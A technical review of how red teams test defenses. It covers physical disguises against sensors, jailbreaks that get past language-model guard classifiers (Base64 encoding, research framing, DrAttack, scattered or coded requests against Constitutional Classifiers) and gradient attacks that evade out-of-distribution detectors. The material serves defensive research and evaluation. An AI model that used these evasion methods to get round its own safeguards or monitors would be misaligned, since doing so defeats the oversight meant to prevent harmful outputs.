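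### Plain disguise as an unfamiliar input

RAND's findings weaken the case for spending most of a red team's budget on computed patterns, at least for distant cameras. They also give more reason to test unfamiliar inputs, because most of the low-cost tricks that worked used such inputs. Retraining on reflectors restored the radar software's score, which suggests that the software had failed for lack of examples. The researchers likewise propose training the audio software on many sampling rates. A test limited to small perturbations would probably have missed both tricks.

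Some disguises would also fool a human guard, so a red team learns little about AI from them. The team can identify these disguises by showing the same scene to a person. Root could hear the Marines giggling under their box, so a guard beside the sensor would presumably have caught them. Radio transmitters that add false objects to a radar image can fool human analysts as well as software, so replacing the software with people would not solve that problem.

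RAND's report is probably too optimistic about repairs. It says that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining on a specific example is easy. The KataGo experiments support the claim about specific examples, but new versions of the ring attack kept working after retraining. The test that showed the radar software had recovered also used the same kind of reflector in the same place. A red team would need to try reflectors of other sizes and in other positions before counting such a weakness as fixed.

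## How do classifiers that guard language models fare?

Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a language model has even more freedom than someone walking past a camera, because the input can be any text the model can make sense of. Providers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and many add a guard model that screens the text. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of such guards, that an attack succeeds only if it gets past both. As with combined sensors, the second layer adds less if both fail on the same inputs. This can easily happen, since developers may have trained both mostly on short requests in plain English.

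### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the idea of mismatched generalization, the gap between what pretraining and safety training cover. In its clearest example, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time, could read requests encoded in Base64 and answered some that they refused in plain English.

Wei and colleagues described a second cause, competing objectives, in which training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. Attacks based on the two causes got on-topic answers to more than 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 in a set adapted from the developers' red-teaming, which safety training should have covered best.

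The developers had not published their safety-training data, so the explanation was an inference from which attacks worked. That explanation has held up fairly well. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, by Long, Peng and colleagues, reports that safety training still often fails for forms of language it did not include.

Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Otherwise, each new ability the model gains gives attackers another way to phrase a request. This is a demanding standard for guard models, which providers usually keep small because every message has to pass through them.

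A defender who expects Base64 can decode the text before classifying it, but decoding doesn't help against a harmful request written in fluent, polite English.

### Ten guard models on new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from published collections and 145 new. Many of the new prompts gave a professional reason for the request, such as academic research or a company security test. The table shows five of the models.

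| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts blocked (both sets) | Harmless prompts allowed (both sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
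| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 65.7% |

Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy but also the largest drop, 57.2 percentage points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, and Young suggests that Granite may be a better choice where new attacks are likely.

That advice is doubtful because the two sets contain different mixes of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a model that is better at allowing harmless prompts than at blocking harmful ones will score lower on the new set even if the new attacks are no harder for it. If each model handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets, the totals imply that Qwen3Guard blocked about 91% of harmful public prompts and 30% of harmful new ones, so its drop reflects more than the change in mix. By the same estimate, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B blocked only about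 half the harmful prompts in both sets, so the mix explains nearly all of its drop.

Some of its errors were probably replies without a readable verdict, since Young reports that it allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts. It answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of cases, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. Young considers this especially dangerous because the guard then writes harmful text. In most systems, though, the user would never see the guard's reply. It matters more whether the surrounding software blocks or allows a message when it can't read the verdict, and testing the guard model alone would not show that.

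### Contamination, labels and unfamiliarity

With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so chance can't explain Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop. Granite-Guardian's drop is smaller than that margin. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the new prompts share a few styles and so are not independent samples of what attackers might write.

One possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the developers trained their models on the published prompts, though Young acknowledges that the results can't prove this. *GuardNet* (2026) describes an even more extreme case, in which the detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a published benchmark. But JailbreakBench contains many plain harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email, and a detector that had learned to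 recognise tricks might let these through because they contain none. JailbreakBench was also one of Young's public sources, so the same prompts counted as familiar in one study and unseen in the other. Whether a prompt is new to a model depends on that model's training data.

The labels may also explain part of the drop. Young expected guard models to block all ten "boundary cases", which included a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. Another category included a plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death. A guard model is arguably right to allow either. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but the guard models' developers might have disagreed with them. The 33.8% figure therefore probably understates Qwen3Guard's performance, although fairer labels are unlikely to bring it anywhere near 91%.

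The "new" prompts in this study were unpublished, but not necessarily out-of-distribution (OOD). Nobody measured how far they were from any model's training data, and an OOD detector would probably accept them because most were fluent questions of a kind that honest users ask. Harmful requests presented as research may still have been unfamiliar to a guard model, since its training data probably contained many research questions and many harmful requests but few that were both.

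That makes Young's prompts a reasonable approximation of engineered near-OOD inputs. The test may be milder than a real attack, because Young gave each prompt to each model only once, while an attacker can reword a blocked prompt and try again.

### Reflex-Guard and its threshold

A guard model's results also depend on its threshold. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a small guard that represents a prompt's meaning as 384 numbers and turns them into a probability of harm. They trained it on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts and set the threshold at 0.25. Its AUROC on the main test set was 0.990. They then tested it on three kinds of attack that the training data did not cover.

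| Attack | Prompts | Detected at 0.25 | Detected at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient (adds a computed string) | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Base64, decoded before classification | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack (puts the request in a harmless-looking structure) | 60 | 0% | 100% |

Without the decoding step, the guard caught only 7% of the Base64 prompts, so a simple program accounted for most of the detection there. DrAttack prompts were harder to detect because they looked ordinary and had very low scores. Detection fell from 100% at a threshold of 0.03 to 75% at 0.04 and zero at 0.07.

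According to Ahmed and colleagues, none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027. If so, every DrAttack prompt scored higher than every harmless one, and the AUROC for that attack would be 1. Yet the guard caught no DrAttack prompts at its normal setting, so a red team that reported only AUROC would have missed the failure.

The researchers chose the lower threshold after seeing the attack, so it is less of a solution than it appears. Their figures also conflict. At a threshold of 0.25, the guard's precision of 95.2% implies about 120 false alarms among the harmless test prompts, which is impossible if none of those prompts scored above 0.027. The false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.03 is therefore unknown.

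Even a correct figure might not apply to real users. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on one kind of harmless traffic may produce a different false-positive rate on another, and that collections of tidy prompts can differ substantially from real conversations. The harmless prompts for Reflex-Guard came from such a collection.

Ahmed and colleagues propose using the 0.03 threshold only for prompts with typical DrAttack features, such as a claim to be a researcher. That would limit false alarms on other prompts, but it would hold honest researchers to a stricter standard, and attackers could switch to another disguise.

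### Training on deliberately varied examples

Another approach is to vary the training data more, so that fewer attacks are unfamiliar to the classifier. Anthropic did this for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. It permits explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model wrote prompts and answers for each topic. The researchers then had these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and prompted a model to invent further attacks. They trained one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs. The output classifier updates its score as the answer appears and can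 stop the answer partway through.

Classifiers trained on more kinds of rewriting generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. A model guarded by classifiers refused more than 95% of attacks that used techniques left out of training, compared with 14% for the same model without the classifiers.

For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 actively took part. To succeed, participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that got the model to answer each of ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody did so in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, although nine of the 113 reports described attempts that got answers to more than six questions.

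Sharma and colleagues chose this demanding definition because a novice making a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting help with each of ten steps, the chance of getting help with all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This argument is reasonable for weapons, but it would not apply to a guard against malware requests, because one good answer might be all the attacker needs.

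The prototype was also impractical, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The bounty hunters did not attack that version, so their 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak apply only to the prototype.

A public demonstration in February 2025 went less well. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people who each had at least one success spent about 3,700 hours in total on eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that participants got faster feedback from an automatic grader than a real attacker would get, and that Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged, whereas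 a company could normally fix a weakness during an attack.

The bounty programme also exposed a software error outside the classifiers that let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

### The 2026 version

Further testing revealed a weakness in judging inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers scattered a request through harmless text or had the model answer in coded language that looked innocent unless read with the question.

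These disguises also made the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. Moving a request away from ordinary text can therefore spoil the answer, which limits how far an attacker can usefully go. Cunningham and colleagues point out, though, that the large difference between the two disguises suggests attackers could find others that do less damage.

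The new system judges each answer together with its question, in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which reads the guarded model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while writing) and estimates the probability of harm as

p = σ(W·ψ + b).

Here ψ is the list of activations, W and b are learned from examples, and σ converts the raw score in brackets into a number between 0 and 1. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their raw scores:

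z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The probe partly addresses mismatched generalization. Because it uses the guarded model's processing of the text, it may detect a disguised request that a smaller, separate model can't interpret. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which is why combining the probe with a separate classifier helps.

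Researchers compared four versions by counting the high-risk vulnerabilities in each. A vulnerability was high-risk if an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
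| Question and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last system had the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is the most robust. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage system without a probe, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The evidence is stronger that the newer designs as a group improve on the oldest, since they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts and the oldest system's rate predicts about 19. Anthropic changed some questions and rewards between exercises, so the comparison is not exact.

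Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new design adds roughly 1% to computation and that the refusal rate fell by 87% from the original 0.38%. Most of that drop can't be due to the new design, because Anthropic's more recent build of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

### What hours of human testing can show

People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. That is limited reassurance. Bounty hunters testing the two-stage version without a probe also failed to find an attack that made it answer every question in nearly full detail, but expert red-teamers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended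 systems.

Total hours can also mislead because they combine many separate efforts. A hundred people who each give up after a day may never find an attack that takes one person two weeks. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate for the first bounty programme was 4,720 hours, or about 26 for each active participant. In the later tests, the four people who found universal jailbreaks in the oldest design reported taking 27 hours on average, and the one person who found a universal jailbreak in its successor reported taking 100.

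Hours are still useful for comparing systems when the same team does the testing. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models, although they could get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Neither figure can be used to predict how long the next attacker will need, since someone with a better program could make thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to write a few. Red-teamers who report hours should therefore also report how many people took part, how long the most persistent of them kept going and what automated tools they had.

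## Can out-of-distribution detectors withstand an attacker who knows about them?

An OOD detector is only useful against an attacker who can't lower the score it gives their input. Most detectors compute that score from the same neural network that classifies the input, so an attacker with white-box access can use gradients against both the classifier and the detector. Researchers have beaten most of the detectors they have attacked this way. Some defences limit the damage but make the system less accurate on ordinary inputs, and existing mathematical guarantees cover only small changes to the input.

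### How detectors score an input

A classifier with K classes first computes K raw scores z₁ to z_K, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest detector flags an input when its highest probability is low. Another common detector uses the energy,

E = −T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a constant, often set to 1. Higher energy means that the input is less familiar. The table shows both scores for a hypothetical network that labels pictures as cat, dog or truck.

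| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear photo of a cat | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | −8.0 |
| A fox | 3, −3, −4 | 0.997 | −3.0 |
| A blur | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | −2.7 |

Suppose one detector flags probabilities below 0.9 and the other flags energies above −5. Both flag the blur, but only the energy detector flags the fox. The probability detector misses the fox because the fox's logits are all exactly 5 lower than the cat's, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An attacker can get the fox past the energy detector by altering the picture until the cat logit rises from 3 to 8, which lowers the energy to −8.0. The same change further raises the probability that the classifier assigns to "cat".

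Other detectors use a distance in the network's feature space, such as the Mahalanobis distance. If cats' features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, an input 2 units from the average cat has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 16 if it lies in the second.

A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures an input's distance to the kth closest training example, so it doesn't have to assume that each class forms a single cluster. The drawback is the storage and search time it needs. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) notes that for ImageNet the detector must keep and search the features of 1.28 million images.

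Developers can also train the classifier on auxiliary outliers, a collection of images that belong to none of its classes. This method, outlier exposure, minimises

average of CE(f(x), y) over ordinary images + λ × average of KL(f(x′), U) over outliers.

CE, the cross-entropy, is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. KL measures how far the network's probabilities are from U, which gives every class the same probability. KL is 0 when the network is completely unsure and log K when it is certain. Developers hope a network trained to be unsure about these outliers will also be unsure about other unfamiliar images.

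### Moving images across the threshold

An attacker can lower a detector's score s by repeating the step

x_new = x − α · sign(∇s(x)),

where ∇s(x) is the gradient of the score and α is a small step size. Changing the minus sign to a plus raises the score instead, which makes an ordinary image look unfamiliar and causes a false alarm.

Fort did both in 2022, using a powerful network trained to recognise CIFAR-100 images, with CIFAR-10 images as the outliers. Tiny changes raised the Mahalanobis score of a CIFAR-100 picture of a crab from about 1,000 to 2,800, a typical score for an outlier. Similar changes lowered the score of a CIFAR-10 picture of an aeroplane from about 2,800 to 600. The table shows the results for 128 outliers when each pixel value could change by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

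| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, given the names of the classes | 0.95 | Below 0.10 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, averaged over two networks | 0.98 | 0.79 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the attacked outliers as more ordinary than real in-distribution images. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the input's distance to the training data as a whole, which made the score harder to manipulate. Averaging two networks also helped. Fort reports that the averaged detector's AUROC fell by 9 percentage points, but the values before and after the attack show a drop of 19.

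Detection was no more robust to attack when images were further from the training data. When the outliers were images of house numbers, the attack reduced the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.34.

The attack was strong partly because Fort enlarged the 32 × 32 CIFAR images to 384 × 384 before attacking, which gave the attacker 144 times as many values to change. When the attacker could change only the original pixels, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell only to 0.93. A system that accepts only small images may therefore be less exposed. However, Fort used a simple attack with an arbitrary step size, so a better attack might do more damage at either size.

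### The joint evasion rate

Fort's attacker had to fool only the detector, because a CIFAR-10 image has no correct label in a network trained on CIFAR-100. An attacker who starts with an ordinary image, such as a photo of a weapon, has to make the classifier err without raising the detector's score. Testers should therefore report the joint evasion rate,

J = (number of attacked inputs with f(x′) ≠ y and s(x′) ≤ t) / n,

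where f(x′) is the classifier's answer, y is the right answer, t is the detector's threshold and n is the number of attacked inputs.

J, the share of images on which an attack fools both the classifier and the detector, has to be measured directly because separate figures for each don't determine it. If an attack fools the classifier on half the images and the detector on half, J can be anywhere from 50%, when the halves are the same, to 0, when they don't overlap and the attack has failed.

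Gursoy and Mansard's detector, TriScore, shows how much difference this measure can make. It combines three scores from one classifier, so that an input which fools one of them may still be caught by another:

- the energy, after subtracting each class's average logit on ordinary images;
- fragility, an estimate of how little the features would have to change before the network preferred another label;
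- inconsistency, the difference between the network's probabilities for an image and for mirrored and slightly cropped copies of it.

The detector gives the most weight to whichever score is furthest above its usual range.

Gursoy and Mansard compared TriScore with 15 other detectors on four ImageNet networks. The ten attacks they used slightly altered ordinary images to fool the classifier, but were not designed to evade the detector. TriScore had the highest average AUROC on every network, between 0.62 and 0.72, but its lead over the next-best detector was always less than 0.02. At a 5% false-positive rate, it flagged only 6% to 13% of the attacked images, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

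They then tested an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. They set the threshold so that TriScore flagged 5% of ordinary images. For each network, they used 2,000 ordinary images and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. At each of 40 steps, the attack calculated the direction that would most increase the classifier's error and the direction that would most reduce the TriScore. It rescaled both to the same length, multiplied the second by a weight λ, and moved the image in the combined direction. The table gives the joint evasion rates.

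| Network | λ = 0 (ignores the detector) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 21.6% |

At the best setting for each network, between 86% and 99% of the images were misclassified and unflagged. Excluding images that the classifiers had already misclassified before the attack barely changed the results. At high values of λ, the attack concentrated on the detector and presumably left many images correctly classified. A tester who tried only λ = 4 would have found a joint evasion rate of at most 24% and might have called the system robust.

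The results for attacks that ignore the detector are less consistent. TriScore flagged about 7% of Swin-T's images across the ten ready-made attacks. If the λ = 0 attack fooled the classifier nearly every time, TriScore must have flagged more than 80% of the images in that test. That 40-step attack probably distorted the network's outputs more than most of the ready-made ones. The λ = 0 column is therefore a poor guide to how TriScore would handle other attacks that ignore it.

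Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that TriScore does not withstand this adaptive attack. The same images also got past five simpler detectors at least 99% of the time, even though the attack did not target them, so adding one of those detectors as a backup would have caught almost none of the images.

All these attacks started from ordinary images. They show that an informed attacker can control the detector's score, but not how often an input built from scratch would evade the detector.

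### Training on attacked ordinary images and outliers

One defence is adversarial training. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, combine it with outlier exposure. For ordinary images, their loss contains

CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ)),

and for outliers it contains

KL(f(x′), U) + β · max KL(f(x′), f(x′ + δ)).

The maximum is over all changes δ within a fixed limit, and an attack program approximates it. The terms with β penalise the network for changing its probabilities when the image changes slightly. Another term, for ordinary images, uses a second, normally trained network to recover some of the accuracy that a network usually loses in this kind of training.

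The researchers used points on a plane to illustrate why training should include attacks on both ordinary images and outliers. After training on attacked ordinary points only, the network labelled those points correctly under attack but accepted some attacked outliers. After training on attacked outliers only, it had the opposite weakness. Training on both kinds of attacked point removed both weaknesses.

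The results on real images were less clear-cut. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as outliers and pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255.

| Training method | No attack | Ordinary images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, no attacks in training | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ATOM, attacks outliers | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
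| TRADES, attacks ordinary images | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| HALO, attacks both | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

TRADES handled attacked outliers better than ATOM here, even though its training included no outliers. ATOM did better on some other outliers, such as pictures of textures. The simple example therefore exaggerates how separate the two kinds of robustness are, but HALO's lead over both methods supports training for both kinds.

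For most security systems, the column for attacked outliers matters most, because a malware author controls his own files but usually can't alter everyone else's. The last column covers an attacker who can do both, which is a much harder test for the defender.

HALO's protection makes it perform substantially worse when there is no attack. Without an attack, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.91 for plain outlier exposure. It classified about 84% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a normally trained network of the same design typically manages about 95%.

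The method also did much worse on more varied data. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 and attacked both the in-distribution images and the outliers, no method they tested reached an AUROC of 0.5. HALO's AUROC was only 0.43 when they used CIFAR-10 images as the outliers and attacked only those. Cutting the number of classes from 100 to 25 helped only modestly, so something else about the data must cause most of the difficulty.

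On German traffic signs, by contrast, HALO's AUROC was 0.94 when both kinds of image were attacked. The outliers were pictures of textures, which look nothing like road signs. A detector may therefore be defensible on a narrow task with very different outliers, but this result provides little evidence about inputs engineered to resemble the training data.

Attackers without access to the network did less damage. On CIFAR-10, altered outliers made using a different network reduced the AUROC to 0.78, compared with 0.68 for a direct attack. A black-box attack with 1,000 attempts per image also reduced it to 0.78. These results suggest that HALO's robustness is genuine, because if training had merely made the gradients useless to an attacker, these other attacks would probably have beaten the direct one.

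### Smoothing the score with noise

Retraining a large model may be too expensive, or impossible if another company supplied it. ROSS, the method that Stoica and colleagues propose, works with an existing model. It makes 25 copies of the input, adds random noise to each and computes an ordinary detector's score for every copy. It then calculates the median score m and the median absolute deviation d, which measures how much the scores vary. In this method a high score means that the input looks ordinary:

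S = min(c, m) + max(0, m − c) · (1 + λ/d).

The cut-off c is the 5th percentile of median scores on held-out ordinary images. Inputs that score above it get a bonus for stability, because scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more when the image changes slightly. For example, if c is 0.5, m is 0.8 and λ is 0.05, the final score is 2.3 when d is 0.01 and 0.95 when d is 0.1.

On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack on outliers reduced the AUROC to 0.04 for the highest-probability detector and 0.53 for ROSS. The best version of ROSS reached 0.59, but at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images, it missed 82% of the attacked outliers. That share fell to 51% when the attacker could change each pixel value by only 2 out of 255. ROSS clearly improves on detectors that missed nearly everything, but it would not stop an attacker who can try several images.

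More noise increases protection but lowers accuracy. Without an attack, the average AUROC was 0.91 with very little noise, 0.85 at the chosen level and 0.59 with the most noise. The time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds, because a graphics processor can score all 25 copies together.

The main tests attacked the underlying detector rather than ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on ROSS that averages the gradient over several noisy copies, and found it slightly weaker. They argue that the underlying detector gives the attacker a more precise direction to follow. That may be true, but an attacker who knows about ROSS should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the weaker result may mean that the attack needed improvement. The published figures are best treated as an upper limit on ROSS's robustness.

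### Stable features and synthetic outliers

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, do not need a separate collection of outliers. They fit a normal distribution to each class's features and sample artificial outliers from regions where its density is very low. These features lie just outside the training distribution, so the method trains on something close to the inputs an attacker would look for.

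The network then treats an input's features as the starting point of a system that changes over time,

dz/dt = h(z).

Training pushes the features of ordinary inputs and outliers toward different resting points. If a small attack moves the features, they should drift back to the same point. The method raised robust detection performance from 37.8% to 80.1% with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, and from 29.0% to 67.0% with the two swapped.

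These gains are much larger than HALO's and need an independent test. Gradient-based attacks can fail against this kind of network because its gradients are hard to compute accurately, and a better attack might avoid that problem. Mirzaei and Mathis used several strong attacks, including an adaptive one, so inaccurate gradients are less likely to explain the gains, but they still could.

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also train without a large collection of outliers. They report an AUROC 7.5 percentage points higher than an earlier defence on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 points higher on CIFAR-100. Both figures are averages over five attacks and one attack-free test. An attacker would choose whichever attack worked best, so the lowest of the six results would be more informative than the average.

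### What a certificate covers

All the figures so far come from attacks somebody tried. A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of.

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022) train a small additional network to estimate q, the probability that an input is ordinary. They then calculate an upper bound on q when every pixel can move anywhere within a fixed range. The calculation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if one part of the network computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1.

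The system mixes the classifier's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, giving them weights of q and 1 − q. Its confidence in any class therefore can't exceed

q + (1 − q)/K.

If there are ten classes and the calculation proves that q stays below 0.2 for every permitted change to a picture of a house number, the system's confidence stays below 0.28. A detector that flags confidence below 0.5 will therefore catch all of those altered pictures.

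The certificate applies only to a particular outlier and a fixed maximum change, so the detector may still miss a different outlier, or the same one after a larger change. It also doesn't prevent an attacker from making ordinary images look unfamiliar to the detector. It may offer no protection against an input built from scratch, because the attacker can search for one that the detector already accepts.

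The median of noisy scores has a certificate of its own. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) show in *Detection as Regression* that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the attacker's change has a total length of at most r, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy scores:

100·Φ(−r/σ) and 100·Φ(r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ is 0.1 and r is 0.05, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles.

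This guarantee would be almost useless against the attacks on ROSS. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 2 out of 255 gives an r of about 0.43. If ROSS's noise level of 0.1 uses the same 0-to-1 scale as the pixels, the upper limit is roughly the 99.999th percentile, which can't be estimated from 25 noisy copies. For changes of 8 out of 255, r is about 1.7 and the limit is even higher. The evidence for ROSS's protection is therefore experimental, although ROSS uses a statistic that can come with a proof.

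The stability theory behind Mirzaei and Mathis's method gives a weaker kind of assurance. Under this theory, features that start close enough to a stable resting point will stay near it, but the theory doesn't give that distance or show how far a given change to the pixels can move the features. It therefore can't certify on its own that a particular image is safe.

### Ten detectors that failed in 2017

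Another reason for caution is that earlier detectors did poorly when re-tested. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten methods for detecting small-perturbation attacks, including Grosse and colleagues' batch test. Six were much less effective than their designers had reported, even against an attack that ignored the detector. Against attacks designed for each method, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

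Some of the detectors were neural networks, and Carlini and Wagner attacked these by joining the detector to the classifier. They added an extra class, "attack", with the logit

(1 + d) × (the classifier's highest logit),

where d is the detector's raw score and is positive when it flags the input. As long as the highest logit is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector raises an alarm. An attacker who makes the joined network choose a wrong class other than "attack" has therefore fooled both parts. In effect, the detector had become one more class for a standard attack to avoid.

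They also found that the most obvious way to combine the attacker's two goals often made a defence look stronger than it was. TriScore's results at different values of λ show the same problem nine years later. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks also bypassed 12 recent language-model defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them.

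These failures justify giving little weight to a detector's results until somebody has seriously tried to evade it. They don't prove that every future detector will fail. The ten methods date from the field's early years, and some newer defences retain part of their performance under attack.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that a detector that works against changes of size ε can in principle be used to build a classifier that works against changes of size ε/2 without flagging any inputs. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

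Suppose a system handles 85% of ordinary inputs robustly. For each such input x, it accepts x and labels it correctly. If an attacker changes x by up to ε, the system either still gives the right label or flags the result. The argument then has four steps:

1. An attacker changes x by at most ε/2 and submits the result, a.
2. The new classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of a for one that the original system accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is that close and the system accepts it.
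3. Whichever accepted input the search finds is within ε/2 of a, and a is within ε/2 of x. It is therefore within ε of x, and the original system must label it correctly.
4. The new classifier returns that label, which is the right one for x.

The new classifier is therefore right on at least 85% of inputs under any attack of size ε/2. A detector that resists changes of 8 out of 255 would imply a classifier that resists changes of 4 out of 255 equally well.

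Researchers can use this to check ambitious claims about detectors. Tramèr found that the results claimed for 11 of 13 published detectors implied the existence of classifiers far more robust than any known. It is much more likely that the detectors' designers tested them against attacks that were too weak than that they all made a major breakthrough without noticing.

The new classifier is far too slow to use. If each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values can rise or fall by up to 4 levels, there are 9³⁰⁷² inputs to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector, even if no equally robust classifier is fast enough to be practical. It also assumes that the attacker can find any successful change that exists, but a real attacker with limited access might not.

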